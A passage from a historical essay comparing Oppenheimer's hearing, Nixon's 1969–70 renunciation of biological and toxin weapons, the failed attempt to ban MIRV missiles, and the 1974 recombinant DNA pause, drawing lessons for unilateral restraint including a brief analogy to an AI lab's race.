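The committee's opponents held its advice against its members. Early in 1950 Strauss told the head of the FBI that the Fuchs case would make other physicists "very careful of what they say publicly". Conant lost an election for president of the National Academy of Sciences that year, and a chemist who had campaigned for the Super claimed to have helped defeat him. In the spring of 1952 Urey and other scientists urged Truman not to reappoint Oppenheimer to the General Advisory Committee, and Teller told the FBI that he hoped to see Oppenheimer removed. Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge left when their terms ended that summer.

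Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in July 1953. In November William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The Commission held a hearing on his loyalty in April and May 1954. It examined why he had opposed the weapon and whether he had continued to obstruct it after Truman's decision.

The evidence that Oppenheimer had obstructed the hydrogen bomb was poor. Teller testified that the country could have had the bomb about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had given the work his moral support in 1945. Bethe thought that only the lack of a workable idea had held it up. Teller also said that he would like to see the country's vital interests in hands that he "understood better, and therefore trust more". All eight hostile witnesses had supported the Super in 1949, but six of its other supporters,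 including Bradbury and Dean, took Oppenheimer's side, so the hearing did not simply repeat the old division. Bush testified that the government was pillorying a man "because he had strong opinions" and had dared to express them (reprinted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

Oppenheimer's advice about the Super was central to the case against him, but his left-wing past also made him easier to attack than Conant, who had opposed the weapon more firmly and never faced such a hearing. In June 1954 the Commission declared Oppenheimer a security risk and withdrew his clearance. Smyth, who was still a commissioner, dissented. Later weapons advisers could see that the government might use unwelcome confidential advice as evidence of disloyalty.

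## The US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969–1970

Lee DuBridge, who had signed the 1949 report against the Super, was President Richard Nixon's science adviser when Nixon decided whether to keep biological weapons, and this time DuBridge's side won. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up these weapons and destroy its stocks. He asked for no promise from the Soviet Union in return, and knew very little about what the Soviets had. The documents suggest that he gave up the weapons because most of his advisers thought the country did not need them, though people often remember the decision as a moral act. The renunciation is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a great power can stop while its rival remains free to continue.

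### The arsenal and the plans for it

The American program began in 1942. By the late 1960s the Army had the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, which were meant to kill, and the microbes that cause brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which were meant to make people too ill to fight. It also had two toxins, or poisons that living organisms produce: botulinum toxin, which kills, and a staphylococcal toxin, which incapacitates. Jonathan Tucker gives this list in *Biological warfare*, his 2000 review of Ed Regis's history of the program in Issues in Science and Technology. The Army kept the weapons in refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.

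The stocks were fairly small. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon they amounted to pounds rather than tons, and a 1970 inventory listed 220 pounds of anthrax. Wheeler presumably left out the plant diseases the military kept for attacking crops, since replacing decayed wheat rust alone took 16 tons a year. Because all these agents decay, the ability to make more mattered more than the stock. Wheeler said the factory at Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days, but would need two or three years to reopen if the government closed it. The United States would therefore have needed roughly that long to reverse a renunciation.

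The United States had no settled idea of what the weapons were for. It had said it would not use lethal germs first, but had kept the option of using incapacitating ones first with the President's permission. A retired head of the program suggested in 1964 that spreading brucellosis over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. In October 1969 the National Security Council staff wrote that the country had no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical or biological weapons.

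### Laird's request and the review

Pressure to examine the program came largely from anger about chemicals. The United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah killed about 3,000 sheep. Then the Army planned to send about 809 railway carloads of old poison gas across the country and dump it in the Atlantic. Time's *The Dilemma of Chemical Warfare* reported that critics in Congress had stopped the shipment after a public outcry and were asking why a country with nuclear weapons also needed chemical and biological ones. In 1969 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to cut all $16 million for research on offensive chemical and biological weapons (Wright 1990, *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*).

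Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, expected more criticism. On 30 April 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for an immediate study by the National Security Council, where the President discusses foreign and military policy with senior officials. Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May. Laird's request started the process that ended the program, whereas in 1949 the Secretary of Defense had pressed for the hydrogen bomb as a member of the three-man committee that advised Truman.

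The President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists, finished its own study that summer and recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological weapons, stop buying material for them and destroy its stocks. DuBridge endorsed this in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October (summarised in Wampler 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). Matthew Meselson, a biologist and former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, also sent him studies arguing that the weapons were very risky and of limited use.

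The Pentagon was slow to contribute to the review, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to 5 October, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an index of the documents. When the Pentagon did respond, its civilian and military leaders disagreed. Laird's office recommended research for defence only, while the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the stockpile and the ability to produce more. By October the government had stopped replacing decayed agents until the review was over. Because stocks of living organisms decay, this pause weakened the program before anyone had decided to end it.

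Kissinger's Review Group, which prepared papers for the National Security Council, met on 30 October. The Army ran the laboratories and the weapons plant, but the attendance list in the Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) includes no one from the Army Staff. A rear admiral and a colonel represented the Joint Chiefs, who had to consider the whole US military and had less reason than the Army to defend the program. Kissinger remarked that low interest in the program had been a form of tacit arms control, because attention from senior officials sometimes raises a program's priority.

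The group sent the options paper back for rewriting, with its eleven issues regrouped into three. Kissinger's staff then prepared a much shorter paper for Nixon with four choices on biological weapons: keep everything, keep only the incapacitating agents, do research for both attack and defence, or do it for defence only. Kissinger recommended the last option, with just enough offensive research to guard against surprises, and noted that every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported it.

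Kissinger's short paper left out a piece of evidence in the weapons' favor. The long report of 10 November listed as a disadvantage that nobody could be certain of controlling the area an attack would affect, but a footnote added that tests had shown control was possible, except in a strategic attack. The short paper called the weapons' control and effectiveness "uncertain". Kissinger told Nixon that he needed to read only this paper and his talking points. The footnote would probably not have changed the decision, but Nixon was choosing from a summary that made the case for the weapons look weaker than it was.

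### The meeting of 18 November

The Council met in the Cabinet Room for an hour and three-quarters. The minutes, reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), list fifteen people, eleven of whom spoke, though later accounts sometimes describe a smaller gathering. Those present included Nixon, Kissinger, Laird, Wheeler, DuBridge, Secretary of State William Rogers and Richard Helms, the director of the CIA. The group was small only in the loose sense that any president's group of advisers is small. Nixon made the decision without a vote.

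Nixon opened by calling it an unpleasant subject "about which we have little real knowledge". Helms had prepared a briefing in which he first admitted how limited American intelligence on the Soviet program was.

Wheeler then made the only real case for keeping germ weapons. He said their main value was deterrence, and if deterrence failed they gave the United States a modest ability to retaliate. No other country in the free world had such a program. It cost $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, the enemy's capability was hard to verify, and being unable to respond would be a catastrophe. Wheeler worried about escalation, but he also said the United States would have to answer a biological attack with a massive conventional or nuclear attack, which did not require a biological weapons program.

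DuBridge questioned the value of retaliating with germs. An attack might take two weeks to show its effects, he said, and a biological response would take another two weeks to work. He added that scientists did not know how the agents would spread and were unsure about epidemics. The arms control agency's representative said the agency would welcome limiting the American effort to research.

Wheeler gave way shortly afterwards, before Laird had spoken and without anyone pressing him. He said that the Joint Chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones, and would like a minimal defensive research program. By the end of the meeting the generals were hardly making their argument about matching the Soviets, although *Time*'s *Defense* reported that Nixon had "rebuffed the generals' argument".

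Laird had told Kissinger by telephone the evening before that nobody could support biological warfare. At the meeting, he proposed renouncing it but keeping research and immunisation. Rogers said there was little disagreement. The rest of the discussion was mostly about tear gas, chemical weapons and how to present the decision. John Mitchell, the Attorney General, wanted to keep tear gas for the police. Nixon asked for a simple statement within 48 hours that would show "the right leadership" while keeping national security in mind. He announced the decision a week later, after explaining it to members of Congress over breakfast.

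### Why Nixon gave them up

The US gave up biological weapons mainly because nuclear weapons were a substitute. Kissinger's paper included the argument that nuclear weapons already deterred a strategic attack with germs, and his staff had concluded in October that lethal germs would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. In a more limited war, their effects would be slow and uncertain. An incapacitating agent might help troops land on an island, but the staff expected a significant advantage only in a first attack on a poorly defended country that could not escalate. Such an attack would also have violated what most governments considered international law.

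Biological weapons also had little political support. The program was small, the Joint Chiefs had higher priorities, and Laird wanted to end it. Nixon suggested moving some of the work to the civilian health department, where the government could still get the information it needed. This, he said, "relaxes the scientists". No organised group could make giving up the weapons politically damaging for a president, whereas in 1949 a senator, a commissioner, several famous physicists and the Joint Chiefs had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb.

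Another of Laird's reasons was to protect chemical weapons. The United States had about 30,000 tons of lethal chemical agents, which he and Wheeler considered necessary to deter the Soviets from using theirs. Laird complained that opponents of biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare too, and he wanted the two kept separate. Nixon's formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), accordingly began by abolishing the term "chemical and biological warfare". It kept chemical weapons for retaliation and excluded tear gas and herbicides from the renunciation of first use, so the military could keep using them in Vietnam.

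If the aim was to give up biological weapons in order to keep chemical ones, it largely failed. Mauroni writes that Congress and others did not accept the distinction between the two, and that plans to modernise chemical weapons suffered badly. The United States made no more chemical weapons until December 1987.

Nixon also wanted the credit. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this. DuBridge had also recommended wide publicity, but because he thought years of inconsistent policy had made people cynical about anything the government said on the subject.

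Wright thinks another motive, protecting the United States' military lead, may have been decisive. Nuclear weapons are expensive and few countries can build them, but almost any industrial country could make germ weapons. Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, argued in October 1969 that the spread of germ weapons would reduce the power of both the United States and the Soviet Union, so both had a strong incentive to discourage other countries from acquiring them. The argument is persuasive as strategy, but it hardly appears in the minutes of 18 November, and Wright herself calls the precise reasons for the decision obscure. It is therefore safer to say that the renunciation suited American interests in this way than that Nixon made it for this reason.

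### How moral was it, and how much rivalry was there?

Nixon's public explanation was close to a moral one. He said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and damage the health of future generations. But no one at the meeting argued that the weapons were wrong. Laird did say that nobody could support biological warfare, but this was during a discussion of public relations.

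Morality still played a part. Kissinger's staff considered the political damage from keeping a full arsenal "unacceptable", largely because many voters, scientists and foreign governments found the weapons repugnant. Even officials who did not discuss this revulsion among themselves had to take it into account. In 1949 the scientists who thought the Super was evil had to keep quiet, and most of the public did not hear about it until it was almost too late to influence the decision. By 1969 opponents of germ weapons had been arguing in public for years, and Congress had begun to cut funding for the weapons.

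Competitive pressure was much weaker than it had been in 1949, though American officials were just as ignorant of the Soviet effort. Lawrence and Alvarez had known nothing about a Soviet hydrogen bomb and feared the worst. Kissinger's staff called the biological threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable" and concluded that the United States should not build weapons in response. They worried less about their ignorance because they believed the size of the Soviet program made little difference. If the Soviets had a large secret arsenal, American nuclear weapons would deter its use, and if they had none, the United States would lose nothing by stopping. Oppenheimer's committee had similarly argued that atomic bombs would deter the use of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, but Truman's advisers had not accepted the argument.

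So the decision is weak evidence that leaders will give up something they consider decisive while a rival is close behind. Nobody in the Cabinet Room thought germ weapons would decide who controlled the future, whereas OpenBrain's leaders think AI will. Nixon also had six months for the review and two or three years in which he or a successor could have rebuilt the program. His decision is better evidence for the narrower claim that a government can stop without an agreement, and without knowing what its rival is doing, when it has a substitute it trusts.

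### What the field trials had shown

This account is weakest on the military value of the weapons, because the Army had good evidence that they worked. In the mid-1960s it ran twenty night trials in the Pacific, called Shady Grove. A jet released bacteria from a spray tank, and the wind carried the cloud over caged monkeys on five tugboats, the farthest as much as 100 miles away. In the largest trial, a cloud 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

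A line of that length moving that far passes over about 1,900 square miles. Senator McMahon had told Truman in 1949 that one hydrogen bomb could scorch 1,000. The two figures are not really comparable, since infection is slower and less certain than fire, people can shelter or take antibiotics, and the Army had chosen open water, darkness and a steady breeze. But the trials make it hard to believe that biological weapons were feeble. In his review for Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker concludes that the trials showed that attacking whole cities was feasible.

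Tucker calls Nixon's stated reasons "demonstrably false". The tests had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions, and none of the diseases in the American arsenal could have caused a global epidemic, because none passed readily from person to person. Nixon's statement was misleading about the American stockpile but more defensible as a description of biological weapons in general, because another country could choose a contagious disease, and advances in biology might produce worse ones. Fred Iklé, the director of the arms control agency, later gave the Senate a similar reason for banning biological weapons.

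Biological weapons could kill a great many people, but they added little to the American arsenal. The United States could already destroy Soviet cities within hours, using weapons whose effects it understood better, and against an army in the field it wanted something faster than a disease. For a poor country without nuclear weapons, the same trials would have been a reason to start a program. Tucker suspects that Nixon's renunciation was partly meant to persuade such countries, misleadingly, that biological weapons were not worth the effort. If so, Nixon's public statement can't be taken as proof that the weapons had little value. The private papers are better evidence. They show that officials did doubt the weapons' usefulness to the United States, though the doubts in Kissinger's short paper went further than the test results justified.

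### The toxin loophole

Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins. Toxins are poisons made by living things, so officials could classify them as biological weapons and give them up, or as chemical weapons and possibly keep them. The Army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of the incapacitating staphylococcal toxin. DuBridge thought toxins were chemicals because they cannot reproduce. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff agreed, and wanted to base the decision about keeping them on whether they were useful. Even the Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin was worth further research.

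Members of Congress and the press noticed the gap, and on 31 December Kissinger ordered a second review. How the toxins were made turned out to matter more than how they were classified. David Packard, Laird's deputy, reported on 12 February 1970 that the country could make toxins only by growing organisms. A toxin program would therefore have needed the kind of plant the government had just promised not to use for weapons, and foreigners could hardly have told a toxin plant from a biological weapons plant. Packard suggested that Laird favored research on chemical methods, while the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the right to use either method.

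Nixon took the stricter course on 20 February 1970, when he renounced toxin weapons, whether they were made with organisms or from chemicals, and limited the toxin program to defensive research. The weapons mattered too little to justify the suspicion that keeping them would have caused.

The Army carried out most of what Nixon had ordered. It destroyed its stockpile over the next three years. Laird planned to cut the research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million and transfer the weapons laboratories at Fort Detrick and the plant at Pine Bluff to the health department. But the CIA kept 100 grams of anthrax and small amounts of other agents, including shellfish toxin. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, uncovered them in 1975. Helms, who had been at the meeting of 18 November, testified that he had known about Nixon's decision.

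The order also allowed whatever offensive research was needed to plan a defence. As Wright points out, this meant that whether research was allowed depended on the researchers' motive, which an outsider cannot inspect. Secrecy would make motives even harder to judge, and the government's science advisers had not settled whether defensive work needed it. Ivan Bennett, who chaired their panel on these weapons, wrote to ask Meselson for his views, and a paper kept with the letter is headed "Should the United States Conduct Defensive Biological Research in Secret?"

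### The treaty and the secret Soviet program

For several years the Soviet Union had wanted one treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, while Britain and the United States preferred to deal with biological weapons separately. In the spring of 1971 the Soviets put forward a draft on biological weapons alone. Wright thinks Nixon's renunciation may have helped persuade them to make this change. Negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention that September, and governments began signing it on 10 April 1972. It bans the development, production and possession of biological and toxin weapons.

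The treaty has no provisions for verification. In 1969 Kissinger had advised Nixon to support the British draft in principle, but only if questions such as verification could be settled satisfactorily. The United States signed even though they never were. It had already given up its weapons, so the treaty required nothing more of it, and an unverifiable Soviet promise presumably seemed better than none. Inspection would also have been hard, because a few hundred pounds of anthrax fit in a small room and vaccine factories use much of the same equipment as weapons plants. By contrast, countries can detect a large nuclear test from abroad, as Fermi and Rabi had pointed out in 1949. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring, partly because it doubted that monitoring could establish whether a country was complying.

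The Soviet Union signed the treaty but broke it, speeding up its biological weapons work after the United States had made the most careful renunciation of the period. The Soviet program dated from 1928, and in the early 1970s the Soviets began to expand it enormously, hiding much of the new work in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The escape of anthrax from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 was the deadliest known accident in any country's biological weapons program during the Cold War. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued.

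Many Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Wampler describes several grounds for this suspicion: the retired general's talk of spreading brucellosis over the Soviet Union, the possibility of offensive research within a defensive program, and the CIA's hidden stock. The CIA's stock can only have reinforced an existing suspicion, because the public learned of it in 1975, after the Soviet expansion had begun.

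American intelligence may have made matters worse. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has argued that the agencies used double agents to pass the Soviets false reports of a secret American germ weapons program. If he is right, one part of the government was undermining the credibility of a halt that another part was trying to publicize. The effect of the false reports is disputed, and nobody has shown that they caused the Soviet expansion. The Soviets had already been working on these weapons for four decades, and a military that wanted a larger program could have doubted Nixon's word anyway. More plausibly, the deception could have given supporters of a larger program a useful argument.

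### Whether American security suffered

Regis called Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history" because the Soviets and others ignored the treaty. Tucker replied that this was too harsh, and that many more countries would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had not helped to discredit them. Neither man could know how many countries would have done so. But Regis's argument holds only if American germ weapons would have prevented the Soviet cheating or protected anyone from it. The Soviets had worked on their own weapons while the American program was running, so that program had evidently not discouraged them. An American stock of anthrax would not have protected an American city from a Soviet attack either. Vaccines, warning devices and the threat of nuclear retaliation might have, and Nixon had kept all of these.

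The United States did become more exposed in another way, because once it had concluded that the Soviet program hardly mattered, it had less reason to find out about it. The first annual review under Nixon's order reported in February 1971 that intelligence on Soviet and Chinese work was inadequate and asked for more attention to it. The United States was also cutting its research just before the Soviet program grew, and when it closed its weapons laboratories it lost expertise that might have helped it judge what the Soviets could do. A government that stops alone needs to watch its rival more closely than before. The United States could have done that, and spent more on defence, without keeping any biological weapons.

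## The failure to halt multiple-warhead missiles, 1969–1970

During the biological weapons review, Nixon's advisers also considered whether to stop a new kind of nuclear missile that could drop warheads on several separate targets. The United States was testing these missiles, and the Soviet Union had nothing as advanced. Kissinger ran both reviews, and Laird and Wheeler argued in both. This time Nixon did not stop the program, and the United States finished its tests and deployed the missiles. The Soviet Union deployed its own a few years later.

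### One missile against several silos

The weapon was the MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle. A reentry vehicle is the casing that carries a warhead back down through the atmosphere. Some missiles already scattered two or three warheads around a single target, but a missile with MIRVs aims each one separately. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) traces the American program to January 1965, when President Johnson approved it as a hedge against Soviet missile defences and a cheap way to add firepower. The United States later stopped building land-based missiles at 1,054, and MIRVs would let it double or triple the number of warheads without building new silos.

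MIRVs made a surprise attack more attractive. Suppose a warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. An attacker with single-warhead missiles destroys only 0.7 enemy missiles for each one it fires, so it disarms itself faster than its enemy. A missile with eight warheads can put two on each of four silos. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which happens 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so the attacker destroys about 3.6 missiles for each one it fires. If the destroyed missiles also had MIRVs, the defender loses several warheads with each missile. In a crisis, even a country that did not want to attack would have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles.

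The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted in 1969 that the Soviets could fit eight warheads to the SS-9, their largest missile, by 1978. Four hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American silo. This threatened America's land-based missiles, but the country would still have had its bombers and submarines. Nixon asked how anyone could talk of a Soviet first strike if enough American weapons would survive to retaliate.

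### Why the flight tests mattered

A country can monitor another's missile tests with radar and satellites, but once a missile is in its silo, inspectors would have to open it to tell whether it holds one warhead or several. Neither government wanted foreigners that close to its warheads, so a ban on deployment alone was almost impossible to verify. A ban on flight tests could be verified from a distance and could have much the same effect, as long as neither side had already tested enough to trust the weapon.

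The Americans first tested a MIRV on 16 August 1968. By June 1969 they had flown seven tests on Minuteman, their main land-based missile, and planned 21 more over the following year. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum of 13 March 1970, Spiers (1970) judged that the United States could already give up further tests and still deploy MIRVs that would get through Soviet defences. He thought Soviet testing had not reached that point, though the Defense Department disagreed.

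If he was right, a test ban in March 1970 would still have stopped the Soviets, and the Americans could still have verified it. But it would no longer have treated the two sides equally, because the Americans already had a weapon they could use. Spiers saw that the Soviets might refuse for that reason.

A test ban also had loopholes. Wheeler warned that the Soviets might test MIRVs on shorter-range missiles. Spiers proposed a wider ban that would cover every kind of multiple warhead and require other missile tests to be announced in advance and flown only on agreed ranges.

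### The argument inside the government

Gerard Smith, who directed the arms control agency and was to lead the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), proposed a combined freeze called "Stop Where We Are". It would have banned MIRVs and anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) and stopped both sides from adding launchers. The parts depended on one another. One of the main American reasons for having MIRVs was to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and banning ABMs would remove that reason.

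The National Security Council discussed the question on 18 June 1969. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Nixon dismissed Smith's plan as "a gimmick" but put the case for a pause more directly than anyone else. "Why not stop testing for a year?" he asked Wheeler. "Would it bother you?" Wheeler said it would, because the United States would be stuck with single warheads and the Soviets might not be. Laird thought one could argue that a ban would affect both sides about equally, but he suspected that the Soviets had moved ahead.

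Nixon then asked why MIRVs were important and whether the purpose was to hit more targets. Wheeler answered "Targets" and added that the new Minuteman could be accurate. Minutes later, Laird said that the Soviets could not see the American program as a threat to their silos. Soviet planners would have had little reason to believe this if they had heard Wheeler. Smith said that MIRVs would leave both countries worse off in ten years, because the larger Soviet missiles could carry more warheads.

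Support for a ban was wider than this meeting suggests. Two members of Kissinger's own staff, Helmut Sonnenfeldt and Laurence Lynn, came to favor Smith's plan. Laird wrote on 26 June that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, but he had changed his mind by September.

The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* record that on 17 July the Joint Chiefs' representative still rejected both options that included a MIRV ban, and that Laird's department would accept them only on strict conditions it had not yet worked out. Kissinger asked whether a ban on testing, as opposed to deployment, needed on-site inspectors. The Chiefs' representative wanted them to check anything doubtful. Smith warned that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

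Delay helped the MIRV program, because the tests continued while officials argued. Johnson had hoped to open talks in the autumn of 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia prevented it. Nixon then wanted to tie the talks to Soviet help over Vietnam, and they did not begin until November 1969. He had told Kissinger in October that MIRVs were the one issue on which he wanted to stand firm, and he did not let Smith's delegation raise them. The Soviets did not raise them either, and Smith thought they might have been waiting for Congress to force the Americans to speak first.

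### The Senate resolution and the two offers

Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, urged Nixon in April 1969 to propose an immediate halt to MIRV tests. Kissinger advised against it because it would limit the President's options. In June, 45 members of Congress warned that it would soon be too late. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution, which called for a mutual halt to the deployment of new strategic weapons. The resolution did not bind Nixon, but it made it awkward to go to the next round of talks, in Vienna that month, with nothing to propose about MIRVs.

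Nixon had ordered four possible negotiating positions in March. As Kissinger (1970), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, set them out, only one banned MIRVs. The offer the Americans took to Vienna did include a ban, and the Soviets replied with one of their own:

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
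| Inspectors on the ground | Required | None |

Each side wanted to allow the activity it still needed. Under the American offer, the United States could have kept producing and storing a weapon it had already tested, while the Soviets could never have tested theirs and would have had to accept on-site inspections, which they had always treated as espionage. Under the Soviet offer, Soviet engineers could have caught up in testing, while the Americans gave up production and deployment with no way to check that the Soviets had done the same. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), written to defend the eventual agreement, rightly object to this lack of verification but do not mention the problems with the American offer.

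Kieninger thinks Nixon and Kissinger added the inspections so that the Soviets would refuse. Kissinger's memoirs are good evidence for this, since he wrote that the offer would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations". But the Joint Chiefs had already been insisting on inspectors since Johnson's time. John McCloy, who chaired the President's outside committee on arms control, doubted that inspectors were needed. His committee and Kissinger's scientific advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a ban on both MIRVs and ABMs without them, and in June McCloy complained to Nixon that the American proposal had been unreasonable.

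By that summer the Americans had finished testing. The Soviets would have accepted only a ban on tests, production and deployment together. They, rather than the Americans, would have had trouble verifying it, because they could not see what was inside an American silo.

### Deployment and regret

Deployment of the first Minuteman missiles with MIRVs is usually dated to June 1970, though Kieninger gives 1971 or 1972. The agreements that Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972 limited each country to two ABM sites and froze the number of missile launchers, but did not limit warheads. Kissinger's deputy calculated that the United States then had about 5,900 warheads to the Soviets' 3,700, and Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs.

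Kissinger had become alarmed by May 1973, when he proposed a freeze that would have barred the Soviets from testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the Americans kept theirs. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The Soviets began testing MIRVs that summer and deploying them in 1974, after which they added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford agreed to limit each side to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, which was far too high a ceiling to protect either side's silos.

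*MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), a post by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon on the blog Arms Control Wonk, collects Kissinger's later remarks about multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs). On 3 December 1974 he told reporters he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Five years later he told the Senate that the United States and the Soviet Union would both have been better off if they could have avoided developing MIRVs.

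The first statement suggests that Kissinger had failed to see what would happen, which is hard to believe. Lynn had sent him the calculation about 3,200 Soviet warheads in June 1969, and in July 1970 Kissinger wrote to Nixon about the danger to American silos once the Soviets had MIRVs too. This is probably the memorandum on which Nixon wrote "a very thoughtful paper", listed in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. An aide had remarked that its forecast was bad enough to make one wonder why the United States would want an agreement at all. Kissinger knew the consequences, but they were some years away, and he seems to have given them too little weight against an immediate advantage.

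### Whether a ban was possible

The risk that the Soviets would build a large missile defence was a real reason to start the MIRV program in 1965, but a poor reason to refuse to trade the program away five years later. The United States still could not rule out such a defence. The Soviets had nearly finished 64 launchers around Moscow, and American analysts worried that they might secretly convert anti-aircraft missiles across the country to missile defence. But a strict limit on ABMs would have removed most of this danger, and the White House resisted a complete ban partly because it would have made MIRVs harder to justify. David Packard, Laird's deputy, wrote in July 1970 that MIRVs would be easier to defend before Congress if the Soviets kept a defence around their capital. The United States also continued the program after the 1972 treaty had limited each side to two missile defence sites.

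The Pentagon's attachment to MIRVs is a better explanation. The Soviets were adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and the United States had no other new offensive weapon close to deployment. The Joint Chiefs had approved Johnson's negotiating position in 1968 only after the first MIRV test. Had Nixon traded MIRVs away, they might well have opposed the whole agreement, and senators who had voted for a resolution might have been less willing to vote for a treaty over the Chiefs' objections. But Nixon never tested this by pressing the Chiefs to accept a ban, and the 72–6 vote suggests he had more than enough support to try.

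Kissinger's defenders can also argue that the Soviets would have refused. They had turned down a freeze in 1964 because they were behind, and they were behind on MIRVs in 1970. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were very smart to suggest banning something only the Americans had. But their refusal in Vienna came when American testing was nearly complete, so it is weak evidence of what they would have said a year earlier. In July 1969 Smith heard that low-level Soviet officials were saying the two countries could quickly agree on a test ban. He called this irresponsible chit-chat, and it may have been, but the American government never made an offer that would have shown whether the Soviets would agree.

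Proposing a halt to the Soviets would have risked little. They did not start testing MIRVs until four years after Nixon asked Wheeler about stopping for a year, so the United States could have paused and, if the Soviets refused to join, resumed with most of its lead intact. Nobody at the meeting knew that, and Laird thought the Soviets might already be ahead.

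## The recombinant DNA pause and the Asilomar conference, 1974–1975

In 1974 biologists paused some experiments for several months while they worked out how dangerous a new technique was, roughly as Nixon had suggested for missile tests in 1969. Eleven American scientists asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. They had no power to enforce the request, but by their own account everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules.

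### Tumour genes in gut bacteria

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. By 1972 researchers could cut DNA with an enzyme called EcoRI, which leaves short loose ends that stick to the ends of any other DNA it has cut. A second enzyme seals the join. To copy a gene, researchers splice it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry outside their main chromosome, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the plasmid whenever it divides, so one cell soon grows into a colony that carries the new gene. Laboratories mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and can pass plasmids to other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

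Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. At the end of 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, began preparing to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, where they would be easier to study. She described the plan in June 1971 during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. The instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object because he feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes might spread from one person's gut to another's. Pollack recalls in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) that he and a colleague also drafted a warning to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it.

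Nobody knew whether the danger was real. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, and the millions of people who received it showed no sign of unusual cancer rates. Berg saw no danger at first, but consulted other scientists and decided that autumn to postpone the experiment. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that Berg had never planned to put the hybrids into bacteria. However, Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that putting them into bacteria was the purpose of Mertz's project.

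The decision may have kept Mertz from becoming the first person to clone a gene. In June 1972 she used EcoRI to join SV40 to a plasmid that could probably have multiplied in *E. coli*, but she sterilised the material instead of putting it into bacteria.

Berg organised a first conference at Asilomar in January 1973, on the hazards of tumour viruses. Francis Black of Yale argued that the lives saved by cancer research might outweigh five or ten deaths. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the people who died might have no connection with the research or with the fame it brought.

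### The two letters

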